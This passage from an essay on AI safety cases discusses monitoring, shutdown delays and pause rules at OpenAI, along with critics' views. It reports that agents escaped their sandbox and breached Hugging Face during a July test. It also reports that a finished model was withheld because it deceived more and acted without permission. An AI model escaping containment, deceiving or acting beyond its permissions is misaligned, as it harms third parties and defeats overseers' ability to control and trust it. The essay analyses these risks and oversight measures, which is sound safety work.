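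Both breaches happened during tests, which are supposed to provide evidence for a deployment claim. A safety case that starts at deployment does not cover those tests. A developer therefore needs a separate case for running a dangerous test, with its own list of losses to prevent, including harm to people who have no connection with the company. OpenAI's rule that research jobs need an approved safety case partly fills this gap.

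By September, OpenAI knew about the hazard and had extra layers in place. Under its August rules, as Help Net Security describes them, OpenAI expected teams to pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the timing of the September incident. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started to look at it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether it should stop. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30-minute limit.

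This is close to Mylius's example of a late shutdown, where the monitoring works but people do not act in time. The proposal that OpenAI published eight days later includes an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert by a deadline. That rule would probably not have stopped the September run, because someone had responded within minutes. Being able to cut off a model in 35 seconds helps once a person or the monitoring system has given the order, but it leaves open who should give that order when people disagree.

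Monitoring could still have made a large difference in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitors. The monitors raised an alert about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as September's would have come more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI, like Cruise, was testing its fix on an incident it already knew about.

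### Whether companies can make the case in time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if AI progress is fast. Such a case would have to justify great confidence that the risk of catastrophe is very low. He thought one would be technically hard to make in the time available, and that a company without one would probably carry on because its competitors would.

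The pace of reviews and releases supports the first part of his argument. METR spent almost ten weeks on a pilot report about models with limited abilities. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready for release less than a month after Astra. Companies can save time by reusing an argument. For example, Anthropic specified which later models its pilot report would apply to, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was one of them. But reuse works only while new models resemble old ones, and faster progress makes that less likely.

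OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Yet the company also requires an approved safety case for every agentic research job. If the approved documents fall short of the aviation and nuclear standard, approval shows that someone reviewed the risks but doesn't establish that they are low.

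David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and made a stronger criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than older high-risk industries. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he also objects to learning from deployment, which he says guarantees periodic failures. OpenAI's July account partly supports him, because the company found its model's new failures by letting employees use it. OpenAI replies that tests will always miss some failures, which must then be found either under close supervision or later without any.

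Mowshowitz takes a position between the two, and thinks that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI but would greatly improve on current practice. An incomplete safety case can still reveal an unsupported claim or give a manager a reason to veto a run, as long as nobody treats it as proof of safety.

The second part of Greenblatt's argument, that companies would carry on regardless, looks weaker after 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These pauses disrupted OpenAI's work, but they were short and each followed an incident.

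The better counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished successor model that OpenAI decided not to release because internal tests found more deception and more actions without permission. The company may have given up little, since Astra was so new and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would not have served users well. A harder test will come when a model performs well, customers want it, a rival is about to release something similar, and one claim in the safety case still lacks support.
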